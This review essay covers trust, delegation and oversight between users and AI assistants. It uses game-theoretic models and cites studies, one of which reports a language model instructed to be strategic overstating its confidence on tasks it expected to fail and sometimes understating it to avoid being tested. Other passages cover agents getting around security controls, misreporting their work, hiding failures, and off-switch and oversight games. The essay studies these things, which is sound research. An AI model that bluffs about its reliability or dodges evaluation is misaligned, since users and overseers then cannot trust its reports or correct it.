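Counter-explanations are mostly acceptable, because their purpose is to make the user think again. Supporting explanations are less clearly so. If an assistant gives only supporting reasons to a user who distrusts it and only its doubts to one who trusts it, each user gets a selective account. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the system is modelling their trust, and warn against using such a model to mislead them.

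Even if a user knows why the robot started with the bottles, she may conclude too much from its success, because beliefs carry over between tasks. So besides being open, the robot should show her results that are good evidence about the decision she has to make. For example, it could lift a cheap glass first to show that it can handle a wine glass.

Deliberate failure may benefit the user, as it did on average in Chen and colleagues' simulation. But users rely on an assistant's record to decide what to delegate. In the trip example, an assistant that could succeed on eight trips in ten but deliberately spoiled two of those eight would appear to succeed on only six, and the user would go back to booking her own trips.

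An assistant can solve the same problem without spoiling its record by stating its limits. Suppose it succeeds with 95% of direct flights and 60% of trips with connections, and 80% of trips are direct. Its overall success rate is 88%, and a user who knows only this figure delegates every trip and gets 7.8 per trip on average. If the assistant tells her both rates, she books the trips with connections herself and gets 8.0. When she knew only the overall rate, her trust matched the assistant's average performance but was too low for direct flights and too high for trips with connections.

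This requires the assistant to know its own success rates and the user to believe what it tells her. Previews depend less on either, because the user can judge the particular action before it happens. Of the 20 students who used OpenClaw, 15 asked for better previews and 13 for stronger confirmation prompts. Pochampally and colleagues suggest letting users set different rules for each type of action, such as always asking before sending an email but never before searching files. They warn that with too many settings, people may leave them too permissive or too strict.

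### After something has gone wrong

An assistant that has made a mistake can apologise, explain, promise to do better or deny responsibility. Most research on whether these responses restore trust concerns robots, and the results are mixed. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies, explanations and promises lose their effect as failures accumulate, and breaking a promise damages trust more than failing after a simpler attempt to repair it. Denial can be worse than saying nothing. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a study in which no strategy restored trust to its original level, though the robot kept making mistakes, which may not have left enough time for trust to recover.

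*When Robots Say No* describes another study in which the most effective explanation blamed the failure on external factors. This gives an assistant that aims to regain trust a reason to blame the airline's website even when it misread the date itself. An accurate explanation might restore less trust but would help the user decide what to delegate next.

Work on language models has only begun to address these questions. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared routine, explanatory and empathic apologies from chatbots, and found that people's preferences depended on the mistake and the person. It didn't test a chatbot that made no apology, and some participants found the responses too long. *From Apology to Action* (2026) studied apologies between AI agents and found that the cost of an apology, the accompanying message and the agents' later actions conveyed different information. It did not establish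 that apologies restored trust.

Apologies can also become a nuisance. One user complained on Reddit about an AI agent that got stuck in a loop and apologised 64 times. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used this and other Reddit complaints to define 23 kinds of failure, then asked 73 experienced users to rate five kinds each. Getting around a security control put people off future delegation the most. They rated unnecessary requests for permission as much less serious, with an average severity of 1.93 out of 5.

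The failures that people considered most serious were usually the ones they thought would be hardest to notice. An assistant that reported its own mistakes would therefore be most useful where users were least likely to find out if it stayed silent. If its designers rewarded it for keeping the user's trust, it would have a reason to hide those failures, as the robot in the card game did.

People who had experienced a failure were almost a full point more willing, on a five-point scale, to delegate again than people who had only imagined it. They also considered the failure less serious. Mittal and colleagues suggest that experienced users know practical ways to deal with failures. But the participants were all frequent users, so the study may have missed people who gave up on agents after a bad experience.

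Users often dealt with an agent's failures themselves. They tended to propose restricting an agent's permissions after it exceeded its authority, and checking its work by hand after it misreported what it had done. One user threw away an agent's changes, redid the work and began reviewing every change instead of trusting the agent's summary. That user rated the failure as only slightly serious and was still somewhat likely to delegate again.

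## What does a self-interested assistant gain by overstating its confidence?

An assistant that states its limits honestly helps its user decide what to delegate. But if it earns money every time she uses it, it has a reason to say it will succeed. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models this conflict. In each round, the assistant learns its chance of success at a task and reports to the user that the chance is high or low. She then either delegates the task or does it herself. She finds out how well the assistant does only if she delegates.

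The user doesn't know whether her assistant is honest and always reports the truth, or strategic and reports whatever will earn it the most in fees over two rounds.

In the trip example, suppose the 1 unit she gives up by delegating is now a fee for the assistant instead of the effort of explaining. The assistant keeps the fee even if it books the wrong day. Half of all trips are easy, and the assistant succeeds on 90% of easy trips and 30% of hard ones. The one-task threshold is still 0.7, so if she knew which trips were easy, she would delegate those and book the hard ones herself.

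### Honesty, ability and the trust index

The user is also unsure how able the assistant is. In the model, a more able assistant finds more of its tasks easy. Suppose that 80% of trips are easy for an able assistant and 20% for a less able one, and that the user thinks the assistant is equally likely to be either.

Everything the user sees affects her beliefs about both the assistant's honesty and its ability. The table shows how a user who is 60% sure that the assistant is honest should revise her beliefs if strategic assistants always report high confidence.

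| What the user sees | Chance it is honest | Chance it is able | Trust index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 60% | 50% | 2.5 |
| Low confidence | 100% | 20% | Unlimited |
| High confidence, then success | 53% | 73% | 3.3 |
| High confidence, then failure | 16% | 36% | 0.8 |

An assistant that reports low confidence proves that it is honest, because a strategic one would never do so, but the report also suggests that it finds many trips hard. If an assistant reports high confidence and then succeeds, it seems more able but slightly less honest than at the start, because strategic assistants report high confidence more often than honest ones.

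The trust index combines the two beliefs into the number that decides whether she should act on a high report:

trust index = P(the trip is easy) / P(the trip is hard and the assistant is strategic)

If strategic assistants always report high confidence, these are the odds that a high report is true. For delegation to be worthwhile, the index must exceed

(0.7 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.7) = 2

If the user is 40% sure that the assistant is honest, the index is 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.6), or about 1.67. A high report then means a 67.5% chance of success, so she books the trip herself. If she is 60% sure, the index is 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.4) = 2.5 and the chance of success is about 73%, so she delegates. At 40%, she also turns down an honest assistant with an easy trip, although delegating to it would give her 8 on average instead of 6.

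### Why honest reporting breaks down

If the user expected even strategic assistants to tell the truth, she would take a report of high confidence as proof that the trip was easy and blame any failure on bad luck. A strategic assistant with a hard trip could therefore claim high confidence, collect the fee and fail without making her suspicious.

Telling the truth would also hurt the assistant, because admitting that a trip is hard makes it look less able. If she started out 60% sure of its honesty, an honest low report would reduce the trust index to about 1.2. She wouldn't use the assistant next time either, so it would earn neither fee. If it bluffed with a high report, the index would rise to 5.3 and the assistant would earn both fees.

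Arghal and colleagues prove that, in equilibrium, a strategic assistant never reports truthfully in either round. The reason is simpler in the last round, because the assistant has no reputation left to protect.

### When bluffing is the best response

Suppose that in the first round, a strategic assistant with a hard trip values the current fee at κ times the next one. If it bluffs, it gets the current fee but has a 70% chance of failing, which would cut the trust index to 0.8 and lose it the next fee. If it admits that the trip is hard, and she expects strategic assistants always to bluff, she will take it for an honest one and use it next time. Bluffing is therefore worth κ + 0.3 and admitting the truth is worth 1, so it should bluff whenever κ is above 0.7.

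An assistant that values the two fees equally should always bluff. One that values the current fee half as much as the next should bluff less often, but it won't stop, because if no assistant bluffed, failures would again look like bad luck. In equilibrium it bluffs on about 54% of hard trips. Low reports then come from both honest and strategic assistants. After a low report, the user is indifferent between acting on a high report next time and ignoring it, and she acts on it 80% of the time. Admitting the truth is then worth 0.8, the same as bluffing, which yields 0.5 from the current fee and 0.3 from the next.

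A more patient assistant would still bluff on 54% of hard trips, as long as κ stayed below 0.7. The only change would be that the user would give it a second chance less often.

A very good reputation removes even this restraint. If the user is more than about 91% sure that the assistant is honest, she will still trust it after one failure, so a self-interested assistant should bluff on every hard trip, however much it values the future. With other numbers, its reputation can be so weak that a high report loses her trust even if it then succeeds. In that case, it should always bluff only if the current fee is worth more to it than the next one.

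### Understating confidence to avoid a test

The user sees results only when she delegates, so an assistant can protect its reputation by getting itself turned down. Even an easy trip goes wrong one time in ten. If a low report guaranteed the next fee, an assistant that valued the current fee at less than a tenth of the next would do better to call an easy trip hard.

But an assistant cautious enough to avoid a 10% risk of failure would certainly avoid a 70% one. High reports would then come only from easy trips, so the user wouldn't hold a failure against the assistant, and it would have no reason for this caution. Therefore, if the user delegates on high reports and refuses low ones, understating confidence is never part of an equilibrium in which the report affects the assistant's earnings.

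Understating can persist only if the user believes that fewer than half of assistants are honest and treats a low report as a better sign than a high one. In one of Arghal and colleagues' examples, she thinks there is a 15% chance that the assistant is honest. A strategic assistant reports low confidence on every easy task and high confidence on about 30% of hard ones. She never delegates after a high report, and if the assistant values both fees equally, she delegates five times in six after a low one. The assistant understates its confidence on easy tasks to get work it will probably complete, and sometimes overstates it on hard ones so that she won't delegate and see it fail.

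Both sides would have to understand that the reports had changed meaning, which seems unlikely with a new assistant. Overstating needs no such understanding.

### What a language model did

Arghal and colleagues put gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model well behind the best models of late 2026, in the assistant's position. They told it whether its chance of success was 85% or 15%, what the user believed about it, and how much each round counted. It then chose which of the two numbers to report. Because the model knew its true chance, poor self-knowledge could not explain a false report. In about 4,000 trials, it claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail and 98% of those it had been told it would probably complete.

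The table compares the assistant's bluffing on hard tasks with the equilibrium. A robust reputation survives a failure, while a fragile one survives only if the assistant succeeds. With the experiment's numbers, full bluffing is the best response for a fragile reputation when the first round has more than 46% of the total weight.

| Reputation | | 5% weight on first round | 25% | 45% | 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
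| Robust | Language model | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |
| | Equilibrium | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fragile | Language model | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |
| | Equilibrium | 57% | 57% | 57% | 100% |

The model bluffed more when the first round mattered most, as the theory predicts for a fragile reputation. But it showed the same pattern when its reputation was robust and it could have bluffed every time without losing anything.

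The model's estimates explain much of the difference. Before choosing, it had to state what it expected to earn from each report in each round. Where its estimates favoured one report, it chose that report 95% of the time. But when the user was certain to delegate after a high report, it predicted that she would do so only 68% of the time. With a robust reputation, it expected to earn less than half of the next fee, although that fee was guaranteed. So the model held back from bluffing partly because it predicted the user's choices poorly, and a model that predicted them better might bluff more.

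The assistant called an easy task hard in only 33 trials. In nearly all of these, it predicted that the low report would earn it more in the next round, which is consistent with avoiding a test. The low report was the better choice in seven of these trials.

A second experiment used real mathematics questions, so the model had to estimate its own chance of answering correctly. It answered each question once normally and once inside the game.

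| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Correct answers | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Correct when at least 90% confident | 86.8% | 74.0% |
| Confidence gap between right and wrong answers | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |

The model's overconfidence doubled from 9.6 to 19.2 points, mostly because its answers got worse. Its average confidence rose by less than four points. Arghal and colleagues couldn't identify why accuracy fell. The shrinking gap in confidence between right and wrong answers is better evidence of strategic reporting, and it matters more to users because they need to know which answers to rely on. In the game, 56% of the model's reports expressed complete certainty.

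### What the user loses

When an assistant bluffs, the user delegates some trips she should have booked herself, and she can no longer tell which trips are easy. In the trip example, she gets 8 on easy trips by delegating them to an honest assistant and 6 on hard trips by booking them herself. Her average is 7, compared with 6 without an assistant.

If the assistant bluffs on 56% of hard trips and she believes every report, each bluff leaves her with 2 instead of 6, and her average falls to about 5.9. If she knew how often it bluffed, she could work out that a high report meant only a 68.5% chance of success. She would then book every trip herself and get 6, about 0.1 more than if she believed the reports. She would still miss the 1 that an honest assistant would have added, because she couldn't tell which trips were easy.

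Arghal and colleagues did a similar calculation over two rounds, using the language model's bluffing rates and averaging over a range of beliefs. A user who took reports at face value lost 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest assistant. Lost information, which no user could recover, accounted for 71% of this loss. A user could recover the rest, about 20% of the possible gains, if she knew how the assistant reports and was right about how common honest and able assistants are.

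The unrecoverable share of the loss grew from 59% when the user had little belief in the assistant's honesty to 95% when she had a lot. A user who trusts the assistant keeps delegating after high reports even if she knows about the bluffing, because most of those reports are true and scepticism would save her very little.

More capable assistants do less damage. When every assistant was strategic, a user who believed their reports was worse off than with no assistant if fewer than 64% of them were able. Even when all of them were able, she lost 36% of the possible gains.

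These percentages depend on assumptions about behaviour that the researchers didn't measure. They assumed that strategic assistants would always bluff in the second round, where about two thirds of the loss occurred. They also assumed that less capable assistants would bluff as often as a model that had been told it was capable. When they told the model in a smaller test that it was less capable, its bluffing rate on hard tasks was 11 percentage points lower. The researchers represented users with formulas, and real people might be slower to lose trust or quicker to leave.

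### Two rounds and a short-sighted user

With two rounds, the assistant has only one future fee to protect. Arghal and colleagues suggest treating the second round as a stand-in for everything that follows. If ten more trips depended on the assistant's reputation, κ might be only 0.1, and bluffing on every hard trip would then be worthwhile only if that reputation was robust. But they worked out the equilibria only for two rounds, so it is unclear how often an assistant would bluff over ten. A longer relationship would also let the user reward restraint in ways the model leaves out.

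The proof that honesty fails also excludes equilibria in which the user refuses to delegate in the last round even though both sides would gain. If these equilibria are allowed, a strategic assistant can sometimes report honestly, but only when its report doesn't affect its total earnings.

The user in the model is too cautious because she considers only the current task and never delegates just to learn about the assistant. When she is 40% sure that the assistant is honest, acting on a high report is worth 5.75 to her, compared with 6 for booking the trip herself. She would lose only 0.25 by giving the assistant a trial. If the trial succeeded, the trust index would rise to about 2.3, and she could start to delegate. Even if strategic assistants always bluffed, she would expect to recover the 0.25 within three later trips.

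In another respect, the model makes bluffing look riskier than it may be in practice. In the model, the user always notices when a delegated task fails, but a real assistant might lose no trust by bluffing about a task whose failure is hard to notice.

The model also assumes that the assistant knows its chance of success. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on one narrow task and found that, for five of them, stated confidence either didn't predict whether they were right or was higher when they were wrong. *Nudgeability* (2026) changed how confident or doubtful a prompt sounded and measured how often models delegated a question instead of answering it themselves. The median change was about 21 percentage points, and it was only weakly related to whether the models could answer the question unaided. A user who receives a false report may therefore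 be unable to tell whether the assistant is bluffing or mistaken, and an assistant that is often mistaken can more easily pass off a bluff as a mistake.

### Where the incentive comes from

The researchers' prompt told the language model that it was "STRATEGIC and HIGH-ABILITY", that its report didn't have to match the truth, and that it should maximise its payoff. The experiment therefore shows that the model would misreport its confidence when told to pursue fees, but not that it would do so without that instruction. A control in which the same prompt asked the model to be honest would help separate the effect of the incentive from that of the game's wording.

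How often the model bluffed depended heavily on the prompt's wording, ranging from 56% to 86% across five versions tested on the same set of situations. The main results come from the version with the least bluffing, which made the model estimate its payoffs from both reports before choosing. Arghal and colleagues point out that a provider could make a model bluff more or less through instructions that users never see.

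The developer, not the assistant, collects the fees, but training can lead the assistant to serve the developer's interest. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The marketing results concern sales messages rather than reports of confidence, but they make it plausible that an assistant could learn to exaggerate its confidence if training rewarded it for being used.

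Overconfidence can also arise without any commercial motive. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites research in which training models to maximise a reward made them overconfident, while training them to imitate examples tended to keep them calibrated. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), established tests penalise models for expressing uncertainty even when it is appropriate, and language models used as graders sometimes mark a wrong bluff as correct.

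### Paying for results

The simplest remedy, paying the assistant only when it succeeds, isn't enough. In the last round, an assistant with a hard trip would still expect 30% of the fee if it bluffed and nothing if it told the truth, so it also has to lose something when it fails.

If training gives the assistant 1 point for a success, 0 for declining and −x for a failure, attempting a task that it completes with probability p is worth p − (1 − p)x points on average. For this to be positive only when p is above 0.7, x must be 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. An easy trip is then worth 0.67 points and a hard one −1.33, so the assistant would decline the hard one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes a similar rule for tests, in which the instructions would state how confident a model should be before it answers.

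Another option is to reward accurate reports directly. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies an assistant that gains when it is allowed to act and loses points for inaccurate reports. It shows that the best approval rule always gives some assistants a reason to exaggerate. But the exaggeration is predictable, so the user can allow for it by requiring higher reported confidence before approving an action.

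For example, suppose the penalty is the square of the gap between the reported and true chances of success, and that approval is worth 0.04 on the same scale. The user wants to approve any task with at least a 70% chance of success, so she should require a report of

0.7 + √0.04 = 0.9

An assistant with a 75% chance of success loses 0.15², or 0.0225, by claiming 90%. Approval is worth more than that, so it makes the claim. With a 65% chance, the same claim would lose it 0.0625, which is more than approval is worth, so it tells the truth and the user turns it down. She approves exactly the right tasks, but some of the reports are false and would mislead anyone who took them literally.

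The scheme works only if approval is worth no more than 0.3², or 0.09, to the assistant. Above that, some assistants with less than a 70% chance of success would gain by claiming to be certain. The user also has to know how much the assistant values approval. And because the penalty also applies to tasks the user refuses to delegate, someone has to find out whether the assistant would have succeeded at them. A developer could do this in testing, but a traveller who has already booked her own flight can't.

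### Keeping independent records

An independent record of results would be easier for a user to apply, because she wouldn't need to know what motivates the assistant. The record should show how often the assistant succeeds when it claims high confidence. In the trip example, an honest assistant would succeed on 90% of the trips where it claims high confidence, while one that bluffed on 56% of hard trips would succeed on 68.5%. If the user required at least 17 successes in the last 20 such trips, about 87% of honest assistants would pass, but only 8% of bluffing ones would.

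Lovén and Tarkoma note that the number of results needed to detect an exaggeration grows with the inverse square of its size, so an exaggeration half as large takes about four times as many results to detect. One traveller would rarely have enough trips, so the record would have to combine many users' results.

People may also pay more attention to an assistant's track record than to what it says about itself. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews research suggesting that feedback on an AI's performance can influence people more than its stated confidence, even when that confidence is accurate. *Position: Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making* (Doula and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study with 180 people. When users got feedback on every item and had their decisions scored, they checked the AI's recommendations more often and blindly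 accepted about half as many wrong ones. The AI in this study had a fixed way of reporting uncertainty, so the results don't show whether a strategic AI would have become more honest.

The user recovers little of what she has lost if a record only shows her that the assistant is bluffing. She can stop using the assistant and go back to 6 per trip, but she gets 7 only if she finds an honest assistant or if the prospect of losing her makes this one report honestly. Records are therefore most useful where she can easily switch assistants.

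## Can the prospect of future autonomy make an assistant show restraint?

A user who discovers that her assistant has cheated her can stop delegating to it. If the assistant expects this, it may behave well to keep its autonomy. The threat can work even if she is certain that the assistant is self-interested. She then delegates because good conduct serves the assistant's interests better than cheating, not because she thinks it might be honest.

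Suppose the assistant earns a fee of v for every trip she delegates, and could gain an extra g once by booking her a bad flight that pays a large commission. If it does, she never delegates to it again. Let δ be the weight the assistant puts on the next trip compared with the current one. Cheating loses it all its later fees, which are worth

δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv/(1 − δ)

It therefore holds back if

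g ≤ δv/(1 − δ)

With a fee of 1 and a commission of 5, δ has to be at least 0.83. If δ is just the chance of another trip, the assistant has to expect at least five more. If she notices the abuse only half the time, cheating costs the assistant half as much on average, so δ has to be at least 0.91 and the assistant has to expect at least ten more trips.

She can sometimes deter the assistant with a temporary ban. If δ is 0.95, losing the fees from the next six trips outweighs a commission of 5. A temporary ban is useful because she may mistake bad luck for abuse. If one trip in ten goes wrong by accident and she bans the assistant forever after any bad trip, even a well-behaved assistant will last only ten trips on average.

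### A known last trip

Suppose both sides know that the tenth trip will be the last. The assistant then has no future trips to lose, so it takes the commission on that one. The user expects this and books the tenth trip herself. The assistant therefore gains nothing by behaving well on the ninth trip, so she should book that one herself too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier trip, so she never delegates. Li, Matouschek and Powell (2014), in *The Burden of Past Promises*, get the same result when an owner and an employee deal with each other only once. The employee would betray the owner's trust, so the owner keeps the decision.

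The relationship can avoid this problem without lasting forever, as long as neither side knows which trip will be the last. If each trip has a 10% chance of being the last, δ is 0.9, which is high enough for restraint. A user who tells her assistant she will cancel her subscription after the next trip removes its reason to behave well on that trip. The argument also depends on her being sure the assistant is self-interested. If she thinks it might be honest, as in *The Confidence Game*, it can have a reputation worth protecting until near the end.

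### A budget for bad decisions

The assistant may also have to pass up small temptations repeatedly, and the user may have to give it something in return. In *Repeated delegation*, Lipnowski and Ramos (2020) study a principal who relies on an agent to assess a stream of possible projects. In each period, the principal either freezes spending or lets the agent decide whether to adopt the current project. The agent wants to adopt every project, but the principal wants only the good ones.

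For example, suppose an assistant finds the user one weekend deal every week. One deal in five is good and gains her 3, while the rest lose her 1. The assistant earns a commission of 1 on each deal it buys, and only it can tell which deals are good. If it bought every deal, she would lose 0.2 a week on average, so she would do better to freeze its spending and get 0.

She can do better still by rewarding restraint. Suppose she promises that if the assistant buys nothing this week, it can buy whatever it finds next week and, about one time in eight, the week after as well. If δ is 0.9, this promise is worth 1 to the assistant, the same as a commission today. The assistant then gains nothing by buying a bad deal now, so it is willing to buy only a good one, as she wishes. If it buys a good deal, she makes no further promises. On average, she gains 0.6 this week and loses 0.16 later by keeping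 her promise, which leaves her with 0.44.

A longer arrangement works like a savings account. Let W be the total commission that the assistant can still expect, with later commissions weighted by δ. The balance becomes

(W − 1)/δ if it buys, or W/δ if it waits

A balance of 3 falls to 2.2 after a purchase and rises to 3.3 after a week without one. A fixed quota of three purchases would not have this effect. The assistant would use the quota on the first three deals, because it prefers a commission now to the same commission later.

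The assistant also has to believe that the user will keep her promises. By next week she will already have benefited from its restraint, and letting it buy whatever it finds will lose her 0.2 on average. She will keep her promises only if the rest of the relationship is worth more to her than this loss. She could never credibly promise a balance of 10, because that would mean letting the assistant buy every deal forever, and she would rather freeze its spending.

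Lipnowski and Ramos find that the principal allows some bad projects as a reward for earlier restraint, but can't commit to rewarding the agent indefinitely. The best equilibria can take the form of a "Dynamic Capital Budget" with two regimes, and the agent inevitably loses autonomy over time. This may be because waiting can't raise the balance of the savings account above the most the user would honour, while a run of purchases, even good ones, can always use it up. An assistant can therefore lose autonomy without doing anything wrong. Lipnowski and Ramos describe an ageing organisation as having lower revenue but a higher yield, which suggests that it takes on fewer projects but chooses them better.

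Commitment changes this result but doesn't preserve cooperation. In *Dynamic Allocation without Money*, Guo and Hörner let the principal commit in advance and entitle the agent to claim a certain number of units in a row. Efficiency still falls over time, and the relationship ends up at one extreme or the other.

Martellini and Menzio (2023), in *The Dean and The Chair*, also assume commitment. Their dean relies on a department chair who is biased against certain job applicants. The dean would hire anyone whose quality is above 0, but the chair would hire only those above η. Each hire therefore improves the chair's prospects of keeping the decision, and each refusal worsens them. This lowers the chair's threshold to

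η − (V₁ − V₀) × β/(1 − β)

where V₁ and V₀ are the chair's average future payoffs per period after hiring and after refusing, and β is the weight on the next period. If η is 0.3 and β is 0.9, a difference of only 0.02 between V₁ and V₀ lowers the threshold to 0.12. The same method could work on an assistant that avoids airlines that pay it no commission. But the chair always runs some risk of permanently losing the decision, because even an unbiased chair would sometimes have a run of weak applicants.

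### How early luck decides who has authority

In the weekend deals example, the user would never give the assistant permanent freedom, because that would be worse for her than buying nothing. She might do so if the assistant's favourite option were her second best. *Power dynamics in organizations* (Li, Matouschek and Powell, 2017) studies this case. In their model, the principal keeps the formal right to decide, and the agent's power depends on how far the principal follows its proposals.

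Suppose the user wants to travel every month. In half of the months there is a suitable flight, worth 3 to her and 2 to the assistant. There is always a second flight, which pays a commission and is worth 2 to her and 3 to the assistant. Staying at home is worth nothing to either of them. When the assistant proposes the commission flight, she can't tell whether there was also a suitable one.

| Arrangement | User's average | Assistant's average |
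|---|---|---|
| Cooperation: it proposes the suitable flight if there is one, and she accepts every proposal | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Full power: it always proposes the commission flight, and she accepts | 2 | 3 |
| Restricted power: she accepts only the suitable flight | 1.5 | 1 |
| No power: she stays at home | 0 | 0 |

Li and colleagues prove that the best arrangement for the principal starts with cooperation. In effect, the user keeps a score, the average payoff she has promised the assistant. If δ is 0.9 and the score is 2.5, the score rises to about 2.56 when the assistant proposes the suitable flight and falls to about 2.44 when it proposes the other one. The score has to fall even when the suitable flight was unavailable, because otherwise the assistant would always claim that it was.

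Cooperation continues while the score stays between 2 and 2.9. Outside that range, a lottery decides whether cooperation continues or ends for good. A high score can give the assistant full power permanently, and a low score can restrict its power permanently. With other numbers, the assistant can also lose its power completely. Starting from 2.5, six suitable flights in a row would raise the score above 2.9.

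Cooperation is certain to end, but nobody can predict when. After that, the user gets 2 or 1.5 per trip instead of 2.5. She delays this for as long as she can because, until she gives the promised reward, she can motivate the assistant by threatening to cancel it, at no loss to herself.

Early events matter most because what she owes the assistant compounds with each trip. In this example, a commission flight from ten trips ago has lowered the score nearly three times as much as one from the latest trip. Two assistants that behave identically can therefore end up at opposite extremes, depending on which flights happened to be available in the first few months.

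This would not happen if the user could see which flights were available. If the assistant proposed the commission flight when there was a suitable one, it would gain 1 now but lose an average of 2.5 on every later trip, so it would hold back if δ were at least 0.29. The 2014 version of the paper by Li and colleagues shows that when δ is above some such threshold, the threat of ending the relationship alone can sustain cooperation forever. An independent fare search would therefore be worth 0.5 or 1 per trip to the user in the long run. A bonus, here 1 for each suitable flight, can have the same effect. A user may not be able to pay her assistant a bonus that it values, but its developer could build one into its training.

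Kellogg Insight's *How the Wrong Team Can End Up with Too Much Power* (2017) applies the theory to Sears, the American retailer. Sears kept its mail-order catalogue going in the early 1990s, although analysts had argued for years that the money would be better spent on its shops. The catalogue had once brought in a huge share of revenue, and Sears had given the division more and more power. In the model, it makes sense for a firm to honour a promise of power, because employees stop caring about its interests if it breaks its word. Sears may also have had simpler reasons, such as managers not wanting to admit that the catalogue had failed.

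### What an AI assistant may lack

These theories describe human organisations, where the same employee usually stays for years and wants more power later. An AI assistant may change much faster. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) argues that the economic vocabulary of principals and agents carries over naturally to AI, but points out that an AI agent can keep learning after a user has given it authority, so its memory, skills and future behaviour may all change.

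The prospect of being replaced by a new version makes the restraint condition harder to meet. Suppose an update has a one in five chance of replacing the assistant before each trip, and the present version gains nothing from its successor's fees. Then δ can't be above 0.8, so a commission of 5 is always worth more than the fees it puts at risk. But the developer collects fees from every version, so if the user blames the developer for the abuse and leaves, the developer has a reason to train restraint into all of them.

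The assistant also has to care about being used again and correctly predict what it would lose if it weren't. Arghal and colleagues' language model put the chance of delegation at only 68% when delegation was certain. An assistant that underestimated its later fees by this much would need a δ of 0.88 instead of 0.83 to turn down the commission.

According to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, the user can judge an agent only by the traces it leaves, because she has no direct access to its internal condition. In the flight example, she would need to know which flights the assistant passed over as well as which it booked, preferably from a source it doesn't control. The paper adds that an agent must not delegate more authority than it has. Without this rule, an assistant that had lost permission to buy flights could get another agent to buy them, so losing autonomy would not be much of a punishment.

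The user's promises may also be less credible. In Li and colleagues' model, a project needs work from both sides, so the agent can respond to a broken promise by refusing to cooperate. A user who can replace her assistant in a minute has less to fear from such a refusal. This makes her threat to leave more credible but her promise of future autonomy less so, because she can benefit from the assistant's restraint and then switch. An assistant that foresees this will hold back only for rewards she would be happy to give anyway, such as the ordinary fee for a good trip. Restricted power may be hard to enforce for a similar reason. After a run of commission flights, the user is supposed to stay at home and get nothing when she could take a flight worth 2, and a booking assistant has no obvious way to hold her to that.

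*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) relies on enforcement instead of future rewards. Before the agent reports anything, the principal sets the approval rule and the conditions under which the agent must pass a task to a more competent decision-maker. A verifier then blocks or cancels any action that breaks the rules. The agent therefore doesn't need a lasting identity or a stake in future use. But the scheme assumes that the other decision-maker, such as a person or a more capable model, will always choose the best action, and that the verifier can recognise a violation. In the flight example, a verifier that couldn't see which flights were available would have the same difficulty as the user.

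## Can the rules be set so that an assistant's gain from autonomy never harms the user?

The threat of losing future autonomy restrains only an assistant that cares about later tasks. A designer could instead set the rewards for each step so that the assistant gains by acting alone only when the user gains too. In *The Oversight Game*, first posted in October 2025, Overman and Bayati work out when this is possible. They assume that developers have already trained the AI and won't change it, so they add a layer of rules around it.

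At each step, the assistant has an action it would take next. It either acts or asks, and at the same moment the user either trusts it or oversees it. If it asks and she oversees, she replaces the action with a safer one or shuts the assistant down. In the other three cases, the original action goes ahead. Suppose the assistant is about to buy a non-refundable flight. If it buys without asking, the user can't stop it, even if she has chosen to oversee. If it asks but she has chosen to trust it, it still buys the flight.

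Trust in this game is a choice rather than a belief, so a user who doubts the assistant but is too busy to check still counts as trusting it. The off-switch game is a special case with a single decision, in which the user always oversees the assistant and can only allow the action or shut the assistant down. In the full game, though, the rewards give the assistant a reason to ask even if it is sure what the user wants.

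### Why the assistant's gain cannot hurt the user

The proof applies to Markov potential games. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, define these as Markov games with a single function, the potential, that tracks what each party gains by changing its own policy. If the assistant changes its policy and the user keeps hers, the potential changes by exactly as much as the assistant's expected total reward. The same is true for the user when only she changes. It follows that

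assistant's value = Φ + U_A(user's policy)

user's value = Φ + U_H(assistant's policy)

where Φ is the potential and each U depends only on what the other party does.

Suppose that in one state the assistant switches from asking to acting and gains 2. The user's policy hasn't changed, so neither has U_A, and the whole gain must come from the potential. The potential is also part of the user's value, so she gains the same 2, plus any change in U_H. Overman and Bayati assume that U_H doesn't fall when the assistant asks less, meaning that the user gains nothing from being asked for its own sake. Under this "ask-burden assumption", she gains at least 2. So if acting alone raises the assistant's value, it can't lower the user's, which is their Theorem 1.

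If the user valued being consulted at 5, she would be worse off by 3, and the theorem wouldn't apply. The students' objections to OpenClaw's unreviewed email suggest that some users may be like this.

The result also holds for a series of changes. If the assistant switches from asking to acting in one state after another and gains each time, the user's value never falls. But this assumes her policy stays fixed, so it doesn't cover a user who pays less attention as the assistant asks less.

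The ask-burden assumption is stronger than its name suggests. Because the assistant's gain equals the change in the potential, the change in U_H equals the user's gain minus the assistant's. Assuming that this change is never negative therefore means assuming that the user gains at least as much as the assistant. A designer who could check this directly would already know that the assistant's gain doesn't harm the user, so the theorem is mainly useful when the rules of the game guarantee the assumption.

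The requirement that a potential exists is also strict. Leonardos and colleagues show that a Markov potential game can include states in which one party's gain is the other's loss, so the parties don't have to agree about everything. But the requirement excludes the assistant on commission. Suppose a flight would earn the assistant 5 and lose the user 10, she would cancel the purchase if the assistant asked while she was overseeing, and asking and overseeing take no effort.

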